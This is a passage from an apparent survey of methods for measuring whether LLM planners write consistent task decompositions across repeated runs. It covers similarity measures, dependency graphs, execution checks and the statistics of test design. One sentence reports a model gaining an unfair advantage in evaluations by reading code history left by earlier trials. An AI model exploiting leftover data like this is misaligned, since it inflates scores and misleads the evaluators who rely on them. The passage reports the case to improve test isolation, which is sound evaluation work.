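All these methods test whether two sub-tasks match, but comparing two plans also requires choosing which sub-tasks to compare. Pairing them one to one prevents a single step in one plan from matching several repeated steps in the other.

A simple procedure pairs the two most similar sub-tasks across the runs, sets them aside, and repeats with the rest. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) does something close to this, pairing exact matches before partial ones. But an early pairing can force a worse one later. Suppose run A's "Notify the attendees of the new time" scores 0.80 against run B's "Reschedule the meeting to the open time" and 0.78 against its correct match, "Message those people with the new time". If the procedure takes the 0.80 pair, run A's "Move the review to that slot" is left with run B's message step, which scores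 perhaps 0.30, for a total of 1.10. The correct pairing would total 1.53, since the two steps that move the meeting score 0.75 against each other.

The remedy is to choose the set of pairs *M* with the highest total similarity, using each sub-task at most once:

$$M^{*} = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{(x,y)\in M} \mathrm{sim}(x,y)$$

*COMPREHEND* (2026) uses this method, called maximum-weight matching, to group similar user prompts, and it works equally well for matching sub-tasks between two plans. It may still pair leftover sub-tasks that are unrelated, so the tester also has to discard pairs that fail the chosen test of equivalence.

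The Jaccard overlap then gives the number of matched sub-tasks as a share of all the distinct sub-tasks in the two plans. If plans *X* and *Y* have *m* matched pairs,

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{m}{|X| + |Y| - m}$$

Runs A and B have five sub-tasks each and all five match, so their overlap is 5 / (5 + 5 − 5) = 1.0. Run C has three sub-tasks, all of which match steps in A, so the overlap between A and C is 3 / (5 + 3 − 3) = 0.6. The overlap between B and C is also 0.6.

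| Pair | Whole plan identical | Overlap, counting only identical wording | Overlap by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | 0 | 1.0 |
| A and C | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B and C | No | 0 | 0.6 |
| All pairs | 0 of 3 | mean 0.20 | mean 0.73 |

The mean of 0.73 is much closer to what happened, but it doesn't show that the whole shortfall comes from run C. Jaccard overlap also weights every sub-task equally. Omitting the notification lowers the score as much as omitting a redundant second calendar check, even though only the missing notification leaves people waiting in an empty room.

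One-to-one pairing can understate the overlap between plans that divide the same work differently. If a planner merges L and N into "tell the attendees the new time", its four-step plan can match at most four of run A's five steps, for an overlap of 0.8. If the judge matches the merged step to neither L nor N, the overlap drops to 0.5, although the plan leaves nothing out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) handles this with a separate category for a human-written step that the model has split into several smaller ones.

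### Details that a sub-task leaves open

The sub-task "Notify the attendees of the new time" does not specify whether to use email or chat, or whether to include people who declined, so the executor has to decide. Two sub-tasks can therefore count as having the same information content if they state the same requirements, given the request and the rest of the plan, even though their effects may differ.

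The surrounding context can supply some of the missing information. Chen and colleagues call two texts equivalent if one can replace the other without changing the meaning of the whole, and note that this depends on the prompt. For an office that works Monday to Friday, "Find a slot next week" and "Find a slot between June 8 and June 12" are equivalent if today is June 3, but not if today is June 10.

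Sub-tasks are harder to compare when one run specifies a detail that another leaves open. Suppose one plan has "List its attendees" and another has "List the people who accepted the invitation". Two-way entailment would count these as different, while the looser rule in *Chain-in-Tree* would count them as the same. Either could be right, depending on whom the executor includes by default. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record this distinction, so it is more informative to note whether the runs agree on each detail, conflict on it, or differ in whether they mention it. A conflict is a clear inconsistency in content. When only one run mentions the detail, the tester has to run the executor on both versions to see whether the omission matters.

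## How are order, dependencies and level of detail compared?

Matching sub-tasks by content shows whether two plans contain the same sub-tasks, but not whether those sub-tasks are in a workable order. A plan that notified the attendees before moving the meeting would still overlap completely with run A. Structural measures also compare the order of the sub-tasks, the dependencies between them, or both.

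These measures all need the sub-tasks to have been matched already. From here on, each letter stands for a matched sub-task, whatever its wording in a particular run:

- Run A: F L S M N
- Run B: F S L M N
- Run C: F S M

### Order

The simplest method compares plans position by position. *From Intent to Execution* divides the number of matching positions by the length of a reference plan. With A as the reference, B matches at three of five positions and C at one. With B as the reference, C matches at two. Run C therefore looks twice as close to B as to A, just because B puts S before L. An extra step at the start of a plan would distort the score even more, since it shifts every later step out of position.

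Edit distance copes better with shifts. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{lev}}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Turning A into C takes two edits, deleting L and N. Turning A into B also takes two, deleting L and reinserting it after S. B and C are also two edits apart, so all three pairs have a similarity of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A harmless swap therefore lowers the similarity as much as leaving out the notification does.

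Two studies of agents' actions use this calculation. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan applies it to the names of the tools that an agent calls and averages over all pairs of *N* runs. The result is Tool Sequence Similarity:

$$\mathrm{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{j<j'} \left(1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{lev}}(s^{(j)},s^{(j')})}{\max(|s^{(j)}|,|s^{(j')}|)}\right)$$

Rabanser and colleagues average over *T* tasks with *K* runs each, and call the result sequential trajectory consistency. Here *d̂* is the Levenshtein distance divided by the longer length:

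$$C^{s}_{\mathrm{traj}} = 1 - \frac{2}{T K (K-1)} \sum_{t} \sum_{i<j} \hat{d}_t^{(i,j)}$$

For a single task the two formulas are equivalent, and both give 0.6 for the project review.

Changing how edits are counted can separate the swap from the omission. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* adds a move operation that counts as one edit, the same as adding or removing a step. Run B is then one edit from A and run C is still two, for similarities of 0.8 and 0.6. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) instead gives more weight to edits that involve important tools. One of its two measures of a tool's importance is how many other tools come directly after it in a graph of known solutions. By that measure alone, N would be the least important step in the project review because nothing comes after it, though a user would probably disagree.

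Another option is to score order separately from content. Kendall's τ is the number of shared pairs of steps that two plans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of shared pairs. A and B share ten pairs and only L and S are reversed, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A and C share only three steps, but τ is 1 because those steps are in the same order. Missing steps therefore have to be scored separately.

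τ is also undefined unless the two plans share at least two steps. Many plans in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) have only one or two steps, and the paper sets the order score to 0 when τ is undefined. Two identical one-step plans therefore get no credit for order, so using this rule in a consistency test would make a planner look worst on the simplest requests.

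### Arguments at each step

Yagubyan also defines Argument Consistency, which compares the values that agents pass to their tools. Let *f(c)* be the set of name-value pairs in a tool call *c*, such as "date: June 8". Let 𝒮 contain every combination of two runs and a step number that both runs reach. Then

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(j,j',i)\in\mathcal{S}} \frac{|f(c_i^{(j)}) \cap f(c_i^{(j')})|}{|f(c_i^{(j)}) \cup f(c_i^{(j')})|}$$

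The formula pairs calls by position, so it partly measures structure. Suppose each step of the project review is one tool call with the same arguments in every run, and different steps have no arguments in common. The score is then 0.55 rather than 1, because some steps fall at different positions in different runs. A and B have L and S in opposite positions, so they agree at three of five positions. A and C agree at one of the three positions they both have, and B and C agree at two of three. The total is 6 out of 11. The missing notification has no direct effect on the score, because run C has no fourth or fifth step to compare.

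Yagubyan acknowledges this mixing and says the score is zero at any step where the tools differ. But the formula gives zero only if the two calls share no name-value pair. A call that lists the events on June 8 and a call that creates an event on June 8 could share the date, and the score would then be above zero.

Pairing calls by tool avoids most of the problem. *M^3-Bench* (2025) matches a call with a similar call to the same tool, wherever it occurs in the sequence. In the project review, every step that two runs share would then have identical arguments, and the missing steps would be left unmatched.

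### The mix of steps

Rabanser and colleagues have a second trajectory measure that ignores order. It converts each run into a distribution *p* over types of action, giving the share of the run that each type makes up. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions *p* and *q* with their average *m*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

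With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Distributional trajectory consistency is one minus the average over pairs and tasks:

$$C^{d}_{\mathrm{traj}} = 1 - \frac{2}{T K (K-1)} \sum_{t} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}_t^{(i,j)}$$

Runs A and B both give each of the five steps a share of 0.2, so their divergence is 0. Run C gives F, S and M a third each. Averaging the shares in A and C gives 0.267 for each of those three steps and 0.1 each for L and N, so the divergence between A and C is 0.24. The divergence between B and C is the same, so the consistency of the three runs is about 0.84. For a single trajectory consistency figure, Rabanser and colleagues average the two measures, which here gives 0.72.

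Unlike edit distance, this measure distinguishes the swap from the omission, but only because it ignores order. A plan that notified everyone before moving the meeting would have a divergence of 0 from run A. So would a plan that went through all five steps twice, because each step's share of the plan would be the same.

The result also depends on how finely the tester sorts the steps into types. If F, L and S all count as "look something up", the divergence between A and C falls from 0.24 to 0.11, because the missing L is then just one fewer lookup among several.

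Steps that every plan needs can also raise the similarity between runs. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares the habits of different models, so it leaves out any tool that all the successful models used, because sharing an unavoidable step is little evidence of a model's habits. A reliability test should keep such steps. All five steps of the project review are necessary, so the filter would remove them all, along with the evidence that run C left two out.

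### Dependencies

A dependency graph represents a plan without fixing the order of its sub-tasks. Each sub-task is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the second sub-task needs something from the first. The project review has six arrows: F→L, F→S, F→M (moving the event requires identifying it first), S→M, L→N and M→N. Runs A and B are two valid orderings of this graph.

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes to nodes and arrows needed to turn one graph into another. If every change counts as 1, the distance between A and B is 0. Turning A into C requires deleting L and N and the three arrows attached to them (F→L, L→N and M→N), so the distance is 5. The distance between B and C is also 5. This is the first measure so far that treats A and B as identical and still detects a notification sent too early, provided that the early notification also changes the arrows.

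Finding the exact distance is quick for five steps but becomes impractical for large graphs. *GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated runs of a model's reasoning by turning each run into a graph. It approximates the distance by finding the one-to-one pairing of nodes, and separately of arrows, with the smallest total difference. The difference between two nodes depends on how similar their embeddings are, so rewording a step adds little to the distance. Because nodes and arrows are paired separately, two paired arrows may not connect paired steps. The distance is then divided by the average number of nodes in the two graphs. If every edit counted as 1, the result for A and C would be 5/4 = 1.25, so the normalized distance can exceed 1 and isn't a percentage.

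Separate scores for nodes (steps) and arrows (dependencies) are easier to read. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses an F1 score for each, which is twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. A and C score 2 × 3/(5 + 3) = 0.75 on steps and 2 × 3/(6 + 3) = 0.67 on dependencies. If two runs scored 1.0 on steps but much lower on dependencies, the planner would have listed the same steps both times but linked them differently.

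*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the links between steps matter. The researchers damaged correct plans and had a language model repair them from written feedback. When the repair required adding a step, the model did better if it rewrote the whole plan than if it saw and rewrote only the affected part. The average graph edit distance from the correct plan was 0.57 with whole-plan rewriting and 1.92 with partial rewriting. The step descriptions were about equally similar to the correct ones, at 0.993 and 0.979, so a tester who compared only the text of the steps would have seen almost no difference. But when the researchers executed the repaired plans for math problems, 86 percent of the answers were right with whole-plan rewriting and only 13 percent with partial rewriting. The distances also cover other kinds of problems, so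 they are not exactly comparable with the math results.

### Which dependencies belong in the graph

A graph comparison is only reliable if its arrows correctly show which steps depend on which. Some planners, such as the robot planner of Canh and colleagues, output these dependencies. If a planner outputs a plain list, the tester has to infer them. Treating the list as a chain, with an arrow from each step to the next, brings back the original problem and puts A and B at distance 2.

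*ParaAgent* (2026) distinguishes hard dependencies, where one tool needs a value or state that another produces, from soft ones, where a certain order is usual but not required. Language models judged pairs of tools from a library of about 50,000 and found 43,087 hard dependencies and 104,416 soft ones. If those judgments are roughly right, most orderings that seem natural are optional. A tester who included "list the attendees before looking for a slot" as an arrow would penalize run B for not following an optional order.

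Leaving out too many arrows is also risky. *AgentAbstain* (2026) judges whether an agent has completed a task by checking that the required calls occur, in any order. This avoids penalizing harmless variation, but order sometimes matters even when neither step uses the other's output. In *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a customer wants to change both the address and the items on a pending order. One agent edited the items first, which changed the order's status and blocked the address update. A graph that recorded only data flow would have no arrow between the two updates. Checking each call separately would not have revealed the mistake either, because the edit ran without an error.

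The project review could have the same problem. Some calendar programs reset everyone's replies when an event moves. In such a program, an assistant that interprets "everyone who was coming" as the people who accepted must list them before moving the event, so the graph needs an arrow from L to M.

Redundant arrows cause smaller errors. M waits for S, and S waits for F, so a planner could leave out F→M without changing the order of the steps, but the graph would still be at distance 1 from run A's. A tester who cares only about order can fix this by adding every implied arrow to both graphs before comparing them. If the executor uses the arrows to pass data between steps, though, the missing arrow matters, because M would no longer receive the event's details directly.

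*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) examines plans with conditions, written as short programs in which the steps that run can depend on what the system sees on the screen. It compares three generated plans per task by edit distance, by how often each tool appears, and by the set of complete paths through each plan. Suppose one version of run A adds "if no slot is free next week, ask the user". The new plan has two paths and the original has only one of them, so the overlap is 0.5, even though the two plans would do the same thing in most weeks.

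### Level of detail

Suppose a fourth run, D, merges L and N into a single step T, "tell the attendees the new time". Its plan, F S M T, leaves nothing out. But turning run A's graph into run D's means deleting L, relabeling N as T, deleting F→L and L→N, and adding F→T, for a distance of 5. That is the same distance as for run C, which has no step for telling the attendees. If the tester accepts T as a match for N, the distance only falls to 4.

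*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* has categories that can separate these cases. The study used a language model as the judge to compare plans by language models with plans based on human annotations. The table applies the study's categories to the project review.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | One step in the other plan does the same thing | F in runs A and B |
| Partial | The other plan covers only part of the step | "Find a free slot" in place of "Find a free slot next week" |
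| Decomposed | The other plan splits the step into several | T in run D becomes L and N in run A |
| Missing | The other plan has nothing for the step | N in run A, compared with run C |
| Unmatched | The other plan has a step that corresponds to nothing | An added step that books a room |

The judge checks for a perfect match before it considers the looser categories. A step is not a perfect match if it adds an ordering requirement that the reference plan lacks. For each split step, the judge also decides whether the split is useful or harmful. A split might be harmful, for instance, because it assumes that a web page has a button nobody has seen yet.

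These distinctions can greatly change the result. With plans in ordinary language, the main model split 29.5 percent of the human steps and missed only 4.2 percent. Counting split steps as missing would have raised the missing share to 33.7 percent. The researchers hand-checked some of the study's other automatic judgments but not these categories, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The categories treat one plan as the reference, so comparing two runs requires using each as the reference in turn. With run D as the reference, T is decomposed into L and N. No category quite fits L when run A is the reference, because run D includes L in the larger step T.

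Once a tester has found a split, merging the finer steps makes the graphs comparable. He and colleagues built a merge operation into their planning software, which replaces several nodes with one and keeps their links to the rest of the plan. Merging L and N in run A gives run D's graph exactly, so the distance falls to 0. But merging hides a practical difference, which is that in run A the assistant can list the attendees while it looks for a slot, but in run D it can't start on T until the meeting has moved.

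A change in the level of detail may have little effect on the result. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), one model broke math problems into either three large steps or eight to ten small ones, and a smaller model tried to solve the problems with each version. Under each of two test conditions, the two versions led to the same outcome on 28 of 33 sets of problems. The totals differed by only one set, so neither level of detail had a clear advantage. But these were math problems, and the finding may not apply to tasks where a badly placed split could result in an email going to the wrong person.

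### Comparison by effect

A tester can avoid many of these choices by carrying out both decompositions from the same starting point and comparing the end states, much as Styles and Miller compare an agent's end state with the correct one.

In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) test sub-goals by executing them. They considered direct comparison misleading because a task can have more than one valid list of sub-goals. In their test, a model writes sub-goals for an agent that moves through a grid of rooms, opening doors and picking up objects. A conventional program then carries out the list and adds any intermediate sub-goals it needs, but it is not given the overall mission. If the model is told to open a green door and then pick up a red ball, and its list leaves out picking up the ball, the program cannot add that step.

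They measure how often the list succeeds with unlimited help, how often it succeeds with none, and how much work it saves. For a successful attempt, if the program would need *h₀* sub-goals on its own and has to add *h* to the model's list, the last score is

$$\max\left(0, \frac{h_0 - h}{h_0}\right)$$

An unsuccessful attempt scores 0. In the project review example, a plan with only M and N could succeed, because a program that has to move the event and notify people can derive steps F, S and L. The plan would score (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. Run C would score 0, because nothing in its plan suggests that anyone needs to be told. Scoring by overlap with run A reverses this ranking, giving 0.4 to the two-step plan and 0.6 to run C.

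The choice of executor affects the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, also could not evaluate sub-goals directly, so they searched for action sequences that achieved each one. They limited the length of the search and reported the best score among the sequences it found. The best score shows what a decomposition makes possible, but an ordinary executor might choose a worse sequence. A language-model executor can also vary between attempts, for instance in the slot it books. Executing run A several times shows how much the end state varies when the plan stays the same.

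Testing from one starting state is also not enough to show that two plans are equivalent. A plan that asks the user what to do if no slot is free has the same effect as run A when the calendar is half empty, but not when it is full. Testers therefore need several starting states, including awkward ones such as a full calendar, and a simulated environment where they can reset the calendar and no emails reach real people.

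### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what the tester needs to know. The table gives the results for the project review. Its first two rows show similarities, and the third shows a distance.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (normalized similarity) | 0.6 | 0.6 | Audits and procedures that require a fixed order |
| Mix of steps (1 − JSD) | 1.0 | 0.76 | A quick check when the dependencies are unknown |
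| Graph edit distance | 0 | 5 | Executors that follow dependencies or run steps in parallel |
| Alignment categories | All perfect | L and N missing | Plans with different levels of detail |
| End state | Same, if the executor makes the same choices | Different | Finding out whether a variation affects the user |

For an assistant that handles requests like the project review, a tester could start with the alignment categories, merge any split steps, and then compare dependency graphs. Execution takes more resources, so it makes sense to use it mainly on the pairs that still differ, plus a sample of those that appear to match in case their graphs are missing a dependency.

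## How should a repeated-run test be designed?

A repeated-run test gives a planner the same request many times and compares the decompositions it writes. The comparison means little if something other than the planner changed between runs, or if there were too few runs to reveal a rare mistake.

### What to hold fixed

The tester should keep everything that reaches the model the same in every run and save a copy of it. For the project-review request, the input includes much more than the user's sentence.

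| Hold fixed | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The full input, including stored memories and the list of tools | One run has a messaging tool and another doesn't |
| The date given to the model | "Next week" refers to different days |
| The model version and provider | The same name comes to refer to a newer model |
| Temperature, top_p and the output limit | A low limit cuts off the plan before the notification |
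| The state of the calendar and other tools | A slot that is free in one run is taken in the next |

The random seed is an exception. Each run needs a different one, since reusing a seed can hide variation.

Testers can't always apply the same settings to every model. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on recent coding problems and planned to use the same temperature and top_p values for all of them. But the Claude models did not accept both settings together, and o4-mini accepted neither. A service may also accept a setting without fully applying it, as Mehta found with Gemini, so it is worth checking that changing the temperature changes the output.

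### Temperature zero or deployed settings

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times at temperature zero, so that any variation would come from sources other than sampling. They left reasoning models, which have no adjustable temperature, at their default settings. They acknowledge that their results may overestimate reliability, since an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

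To find out what users will experience, a tester should use the deployed system's settings. A second set of runs at temperature zero, where the model allows it, shows how much of the variation comes from sampling. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* has no temperature-zero baseline, which Yagubyan lists as a limitation.

A test can also use tools that always return the same results. This isolates the model's own variation, but it may make an agent look more consistent than it will be when search results and calendars change.

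### Keeping runs independent

If the first run moves Friday's review, the second run won't find it in its original slot. The tester therefore has to restore the calendar before each run and clear any files or memories the agent saved.

Leftover data can also help an agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tests in which its own model, Claude, gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier trials. Runs that share a computer can also fail together, for example when it runs out of memory, so ten failures may be evidence of only one problem.

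It is safer to spread the runs over several hours or days, because server load affects both the arithmetic and the speed of responses. Zhou and colleagues submitted all five runs of a problem in one batch job and did not know the order of processing, so they could not check for drift. It is also safer to record any version identifier the provider returns, which can help show whether the model changed partway through.

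### What to decide and record before execution

The tester should save each decomposition before the executor starts work. Otherwise a retry or a revised plan may replace the original, and the record will mix the planner's variation with the executor's. If the planner writes one sub-task at a time, like that of Feng and colleagues, the tester should log each sub-task along with the results the planner had received by then. If two runs differ at the fourth sub-task, the tester can then check whether the planner had the same information both times.

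Testers also need to choose the comparison measure in advance. Runs A, B and C score anywhere from 0 to 0.84 depending on the measure, so a tester who chose one after seeing the results could make the planner look either consistent or inconsistent. For the same reason, testers need to settle any reference plan and the rules on merged steps in advance.

Service failures need their own category. A timeout is not a decomposition, and counting it as one would make the planner look less consistent than it is. Researchers handle failures in different ways:

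- Rabanser and colleagues retried temporary service failures up to three times.
- Zhou and colleagues dropped a problem for every model after five requests to one model returned nothing.
- Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, scored timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, because a user would experience them as failures.

When testing the planner, it is best to retry after a service failure and report the failure rate separately. But a plan in the wrong format is the model's own output, so retrying until the format is right would hide real variation.

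Some service problems do not produce an error message. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the same coding tasks under different memory and processor limits. Removing the limits cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 0.5 percent of tasks and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Part of that gain came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, so discarding the runs with errors would not have made the two setups equivalent.

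### How many runs are needed

Suppose the tester fixes a reference plan and counts how many of *k* independent runs match it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share is likely to be from the true match rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

At 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.78 for 3 runs, which is almost useless for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.10 requires 185 runs.

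Mehta applies this bound to the share of runs that give the most common answer, but the proof covers only an answer chosen before the runs. Choosing the most common answer after the runs biases the share upward. With three runs, the share can't be lower than one third, even if the model almost never repeats an answer.

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for any true rate, so it is often wider than necessary. If all *k* runs match the reference, a simpler calculation gives a tighter result. A planner with a true match rate of *p* matches every time with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the match rate:

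$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Runs | Hoeffding margin | Lower bound if every run matches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.94 |

Five perfect runs are compatible with a planner that goes wrong more than four times in ten. To show with 95 percent confidence that the match rate is at least 95 percent, a tester needs 59 runs that all match. Showing a rate of at least 99 percent takes 299. If a planner omits a notification step one time in ten, five runs would miss the problem 59 percent of the time, and the tester would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

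Averages over many tasks stabilize after fewer runs because random errors on different tasks partly cancel out. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the typical 95 percent confidence interval for a benchmark score was about 5 percentage points wide after three runs, 2 to 3 points after ten, and less than 2 after thirty.

*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark about what agents are authorized to do, repeated its full set of scenarios five times on five models. On average, a single run's score differed from the five-run mean by 3.0 points. The true figure is slightly higher, perhaps 3.4, because each run is included in the mean it is compared with. In a smaller test of two other models, one model had the same outcome in all five runs for 80 percent of cases, and the other for 93 percent. A model's overall score can therefore be fairly steady even when some requests succeed on some runs and fail on others.

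### Summarizing the runs

Five summaries are common:

- **Mean pairwise similarity** averages the chosen similarity measure over all pairs of runs.
- **Modal share** is the share of runs equal to the most common one.
- **Number of distinct outputs** counts the different decompositions. It tends to grow with the number of runs, so it is comparable only between tests with equally many.
- **Outcome consistency**, from Rabanser and colleagues, is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.
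- **pass^k** is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time, which has only a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

The first three compare decompositions with one another, while the last two depend on whether the result was right. They can rank planners differently. Suppose three planners each handle the project review ten times:

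- Planner P writes run A seven times and run C, which never notifies anyone, three times.
- Planner Q always includes all five necessary steps, but in five of its runs it adds a harmless extra step, different each time.
- Planner R writes run C every time.

| Summary | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity (content overlap) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Modal share | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distinct outputs | 2 | 6 | 1 |
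| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| pass^3 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 |

P looks more consistent than Q by modal share but less consistent by mean similarity. R never does what the user asked, yet it has a perfect score on every measure except pass^3. For an assistant that acts without supervision, pass^k is the most useful of the five measures, because a user cares more about getting the right result every time than about getting the same plan. The other four help explain a low pass^k.

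Outcome consistency also comes out too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2. Averaging over more tasks does not remove this error, because it is always in the same direction.

### Why pairs are not independent observations

Ten runs make 45 pairs but only ten observations. If nine runs list the same sub-tasks and the tenth leaves one out, that single omission makes nine of the 45 pairs, or 20 percent, disagree.

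If a tester treated the 45 pairs as independent, the usual formula would put the true rate of agreement between 68 and 92 percent. A standard method called the Wilson interval, applied to the ten runs instead, puts the true share of A-like runs between 60 and 98 percent. If the planner writes only plans A and C, two runs would then agree between 52 and 96 percent of the time, a range almost twice as wide as the first.

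The tester can check how much a result depends on any single run by leaving out one run at a time and recalculating. Here the mean content overlap is 0.92, but it rises to 1 without the one run that differs. When the test covers many requests, the tester can resample whole requests, keeping each request's runs together.

Measured agreement also depends on how many runs are compared. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined the same simulated financial data three times and drew a yes-or-no conclusion each time. For one model, Terra, all three conclusions matched on 70 percent of samples, while pairs of runs disagreed 20 percent of the time. Both figures fit the same results because one of the three pairs still agrees when three yes-or-no answers are not unanimous.

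### Separating tasks from runs

Success can vary because some tasks are harder than others, or because the agent does different things on the same task. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the first as a share of the total:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between tasks and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the variance between runs of the same task. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks has an ICC of 1, while one with a 60 percent chance on every task has an ICC of 0.

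Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, in October 2025. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-5 seems to have been less consistent than GPT-4o. The variance between runs was about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, so two GPT-5 runs on the same question were about twice as likely to disagree on whether they succeeded. Mustahsan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate, because it had an ICC of 0.629 and GPT-4o had 0.304. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it did well on some questions and badly on others. GPT-4o was right only 6.6 percent of the time and failed most questions consistently, so its results differed little between questions, which lowered its ICC.

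The ICC is easier to interpret when two agents are equally accurate on the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues imagine two agents that are both right 73 percent of the time, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs of the first would disagree about 13 percent of the time, and two runs of the second about 28 percent. When the agents' accuracy or tasks differ, testers should also report the variance between runs.

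A reliable ICC estimate also needs enough runs per question. With two runs per question, GPT-4o's ICC estimate on the hardest questions was 0.428 instead of 0.304, because some of the randomness between runs was counted as differences between questions. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

Zhou and colleagues used the same split to decide whether to spend a budget on more runs or more tasks. If *N* tasks each have *R* runs, the variance of the average score is

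$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

Repeating each task more times reduces only the error from run-to-run variation. On the 99 coding problems tested, the median intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.744, and even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14 percent. Adding tasks is therefore usually better than adding runs for estimating average performance, but testing whether a planner is consistent on one particular request requires repeating that request.

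Pooling all the runs as if each were a separate task can give a confidence interval of the wrong width. In one study of 99 problems, pooling made the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on those 99.

### Separating intent, phrasing and model uncertainty

A test with several requests and several wordings of each can divide the variation further. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, split the variance of a model's response *v* into three parts, where *I* is the intent and *p* is the prompt that expresses it:

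$$\text{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[v \mid I])}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(E[v \mid p] \mid I)]}_{\text{phrasing}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(v \mid p)]}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The first part is how much the average response changes when the user wants something different. The second is how much it changes when the user wants the same thing but words it differently. The third is how much responses still vary when the prompt stays the same. Dividing each part by the total gives shares that add up to 1.

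For example, suppose a planner includes the notification in 90 percent of runs with one wording of the project-review request and 70 percent with another. The variance due to phrasing is 0.01, and the average variance between runs of the same wording is 0.15. Phrasing accounts for only about 6 percent of the total variance on this request, but it can still matter a great deal in practice, because the change of wording triples the omission rate from 10 to 30 percent.

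Kunievsky and Evans asked five Llama and Gemma models to estimate quantities, such as how many bicycles cross a bridge in an hour. They varied the intent by changing a detail, such as the time of day, and produced 10 wordings of each question by translating it through other languages and back into English. Each model answered each version 25 times at a temperature of 1. On average, intent accounted for 38.5 percent of the variance in answers, phrasing for 15.7 percent and model uncertainty for 45.8 percent. Lower temperatures reduced the share due to model uncertainty, especially for the smaller models.

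These averages barely changed with 5 responses per version instead of 25. But in another check, which tried different statistical assumptions, phrasing's share was about 26 percent or more in every case. The division between phrasing and model uncertainty is therefore less certain than the first check suggests. Some of phrasing's share may also reflect changes in meaning, since one human reviewer judged that 5 percent of a sample of rewordings had not kept the original intent, and another judged that 9 percent had not.

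The questions had numerical answers, so the percentages do not apply directly to decompositions. Kunievsky and Evans show how to extend the method to free text with embeddings, but these can miss a reversed instruction. For plans, a tester could instead record whether each possible sub-task is present (1) or absent (0), then split the variance for each sub-task separately. This would show, for instance, whether the notification disappears mainly under certain wordings or at random under all of them.

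## How consistent are the sub-tasks that models write down?

Few studies compare the plans that a model writes for the same input on different runs. These studies use very different tests, and some start from a recording of finished work instead of a request.

### A desktop planner, run five times

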